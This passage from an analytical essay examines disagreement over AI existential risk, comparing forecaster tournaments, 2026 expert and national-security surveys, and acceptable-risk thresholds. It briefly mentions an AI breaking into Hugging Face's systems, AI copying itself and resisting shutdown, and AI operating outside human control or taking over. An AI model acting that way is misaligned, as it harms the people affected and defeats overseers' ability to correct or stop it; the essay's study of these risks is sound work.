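Many of the sceptics thought their own forecasts were worryingly high. This suggests that the two groups may have disagreed less about how much risk is acceptable than about how large the risk is, since someone who would accept a 10% risk has no reason to worry about a 0.12% risk.

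#### The same gap under two safety rules

A gap like this can matter a great deal when people share a threshold, such as the British safety limits described earlier. Suppose that an existential catastrophe would kill everyone and that the risk is the same every year until 2100. The sceptics' 0.12% then gives each person about a 1 in 64,000 chance of dying this way each year, well below the British limit of 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public. The worried group's 20% gives about 1 in 350, nearly 30 times the limit.

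But the stricter British rule for large accidents, if extended to one that killed everybody, would allow a risk of only about 1 in 800 billion a year, and even the sceptics' estimate is far above that. Choosing between these rules means judging how much worse it is for everyone to die at once, so whether the sceptics should go ahead would depend on values.

#### Which forecasters have done better since

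Theoretical arguments didn't persuade the sceptics, who said they would change their minds if AI demonstrated dangerous abilities in the real world. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is such a demonstration, although breaking into a company's systems is easier for an AI than copying itself and resisting shutdown.

Superforecasters have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In an earlier tournament run by the institute, they gave an average probability of 9.7% to AI advances that then happened, while experts gave them 24.6%, according to the Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median expert put it at 3%. The experts' better record on capabilities gives some support to their shorter timelines, but it is weaker evidence about whether a very capable AI would turn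 on people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* treats the link between short-term accuracy and views on long-term risk as an open question.

### What experts estimate now

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. The answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance at 2% if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if it could by then match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical work. An expert who would accept a risk of up to 5% might therefore switch sides after changing their mind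 only about the speed of progress.

Two other surveys from 2026 give higher numbers for broader or different events. Researchers from the University of Queensland and MIT questioned 272 AI experts over several rounds, showing them each other's anonymous answers between rounds (University of Queensland, *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes*, 2026; TechTarget, *MIT study warns of major AI risk*). *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 people who work on American national security, most of them current or former government officials. The older survey by Grace and colleagues is still the best-known source for P(doom) itself (discussed in Scientific American, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*).

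| Reported by | Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific American | AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | Half gave 5% or more |
| University of Queensland | 272 AI experts, 2026 | Mass casualties, major global economic disruption or comparable harm within 5 years | At least 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people by 2100 | Median of 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
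| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | 111 national security practitioners, 2026 | AI operates outside human control within 10 years | Median of 33% |

None of the three 2026 surveys included a question about extinction alone, so these numbers don't show a trend in P(doom). For example, a global financial crash might count as a catastrophe in the Queensland study but not in the others.

Survey results also depend on how the questions are framed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, refused to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought its questions assumed the point of view of people who fear extinction. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Only 3%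 gave priority to existential risk. Tech Brew (2025) adds that 54% of the researchers expected more benefits than risks and only 9% the reverse, though they answered in the summer of 2024, before the recent rapid progress. These results are compatible with those of Grace and colleagues, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation.

Opinion among researchers may have changed since then. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could want this because they have a high P(doom), have a low threshold, or think very little would be lost by slowing down.

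### People who gave both numbers

The national security survey is unusual because it asked people both how likely they thought a catastrophe was, defined as at least 10 million deaths, and how much risk of one they would accept to keep the United States ahead in AI. Among those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they would accept (Institute for Security and Technology, *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026).

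Most respondents who thought the risk reached their limit did not give a high estimate of it. Only 40% of all respondents saw at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. If roughly the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them gave an estimate below 5% and still thought it reached their limit, so their limit must also have been below 5%.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that respondents were "deeply split" on how much risk is acceptable. So among people who gave both an estimate of the risk and a threshold for accepting it, the thresholds varied a great deal, as did the estimates. Some of the variation in thresholds may come from different beliefs about what American leadership in AI would achieve, but some probably reflects different values.

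The survey has clear limits. The institute found respondents through its professional contacts and their suggestions. It sent 350 invitations and got 111 completed answers, so people already worried about AI may have been more likely to reply. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, funded the survey. The threshold question also concerned national power, and someone who would accept very little risk to stay ahead of China might accept much more to cure cancer.

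### What the studies of disagreement could miss

Koçak and colleagues cite the forecasters' project as independent support for their conclusion that the dispute is mainly about causes and forecasts. But the researchers in both studies chose the opposing sides by what each side expected to happen. The forecasters' project recruited people who disagreed strongly about the probability of catastrophe, and the podcast study paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones. Ana and Ben both put the risk at 5%, so the forecasters' project would have had no reason to put them on opposite sides. The podcast study would probably have labelled them both pessimistic and never compared them.

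These studies are therefore good evidence about why people's estimates differ, but they can't show how much of the wider argument comes from different thresholds for acceptable risk. LeCun and Yampolskiy both find extinction unacceptable, but we can't infer from that whether either would accept a 1% chance of it.

Speakers also leave many of their values unstated. Across all the podcast debates, 42.5% of the value premises that the models identified were implicit. The researchers answer that their method recovers these premises and counts them. That is a fair defence when an argument depends on the missing value. But LeCun's argument doesn't need a threshold for acceptable risk, because he thinks the risk is small and manageable. If he came to believe it was 20%, he would have to decide how much risk was too much. He has never had to make that decision, so a model can't recover it from his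 argument.

Even the 11.1% for values covers more than morality. Andreessen, another podcast guest, argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models classified this as a value, but it is a standard of evidence. A critic and an optimist might want the same future but disagree about who has to prove what.

Podcast guests also differ from the public. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, the median answer was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Yet most Americans want AI to develop more slowly. Their caution apparently doesn't come from expecting more disasters than the experts do. They may tolerate less risk from a technology they didn't choose, or they may be thinking about other harms, such as the job losses that worried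 people in the CBS News poll.

### Values behind the forecasts

People's values might also influence what they expect to happen. Someone who has spent a career building AI has a motive to believe it will turn out well, and someone who dislikes big technology companies may find stories of disaster easier to believe. In either case, a dispute that looked like Carla and Dev's would partly be about values, and new evidence might not settle it.

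There are some signs that wishful thinking and group loyalty affect people's views about AI. Podcast guests from industry were less likely than others to be pessimistic about AI. That fits wishful thinking, but people in industry may also know more about how companies control their systems, and pessimists may avoid working there or leave. For both groups of forecasters, one of the most informative questions would have been whether their own peers would change their minds. This could reflect group loyalty, or a sensible belief that well-informed peers would change their minds only for a good reason.

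The two groups of forecasters also reasoned differently. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. The worried participants started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Sceptics were also better at meeting deadlines and spent longer on each question, so the Forecasting Research Institute wondered whether personality played a part. It proposed studying this but had no personality data.

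A reader of the institute's summary offered a simpler explanation. Anyone who predicts a break with the past has to argue at length that the past is a bad guide, while a sceptic can just point out that nothing like this has ever happened. If so, the worried group's preference for theory might result from its forecast rather than cause it.

In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) thinks sincere differences in assumptions explain most of the disagreement, and he rejects self-interest as the main cause. He points out that many people who worry about extinction have given up fortunes they could have made by building AI, and that sceptics want to stay alive at least as much as they want to get rich. This is persuasive about conscious motives, but people could still be biased without noticing it, especially when the money comes now and the danger is uncertain.

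Research on climate change is a reason to take that kind of bias seriously. In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that Americans with different cultural values disagreed more about the danger of climate change when they knew more science and were better with numbers. Knowledge seemed to help people defend what their group already believed. AI has not divided Americans as cleanly so far, since majorities of both parties say it is developing too quickly. Koçak and colleagues worry that disagreements now based on forecasts could become conflicts of identity, which evidence would do much less to resolve.

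### Where values decide

Some of the disputes would clearly end if people agreed about what will happen. Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long alignment will take, while the dispute between MIRI and the gradualists is largely about whether people will be able to learn from early failures.

Forecasts can't resolve Häggström's dispute with Bostrom's analysis, which counts only people alive today. In the earlier comparison, counting humanity's whole future instead lengthened the best wait from eight months to 29 years, even though the risk from AI and the speed of safety work stayed the same. A better understanding of AI would change both numbers, but it couldn't settle whether to count people who don't exist yet. Häggström could also accept all of Bostrom's forecasts and still object that nobody had asked the public.

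Jones's two planners differ only in risk aversion, but one would run a 33% risk of extinction and the other would stop at about 4%. Once people agree on the risks, the argument about China also depends on values, because they could expect the same kind of Chinese-led world and still disagree about how bad it would be.

Values matter most when people disagree, as Richard Sutton does with the critics, about whether an AI takeover would be a catastrophe at all.
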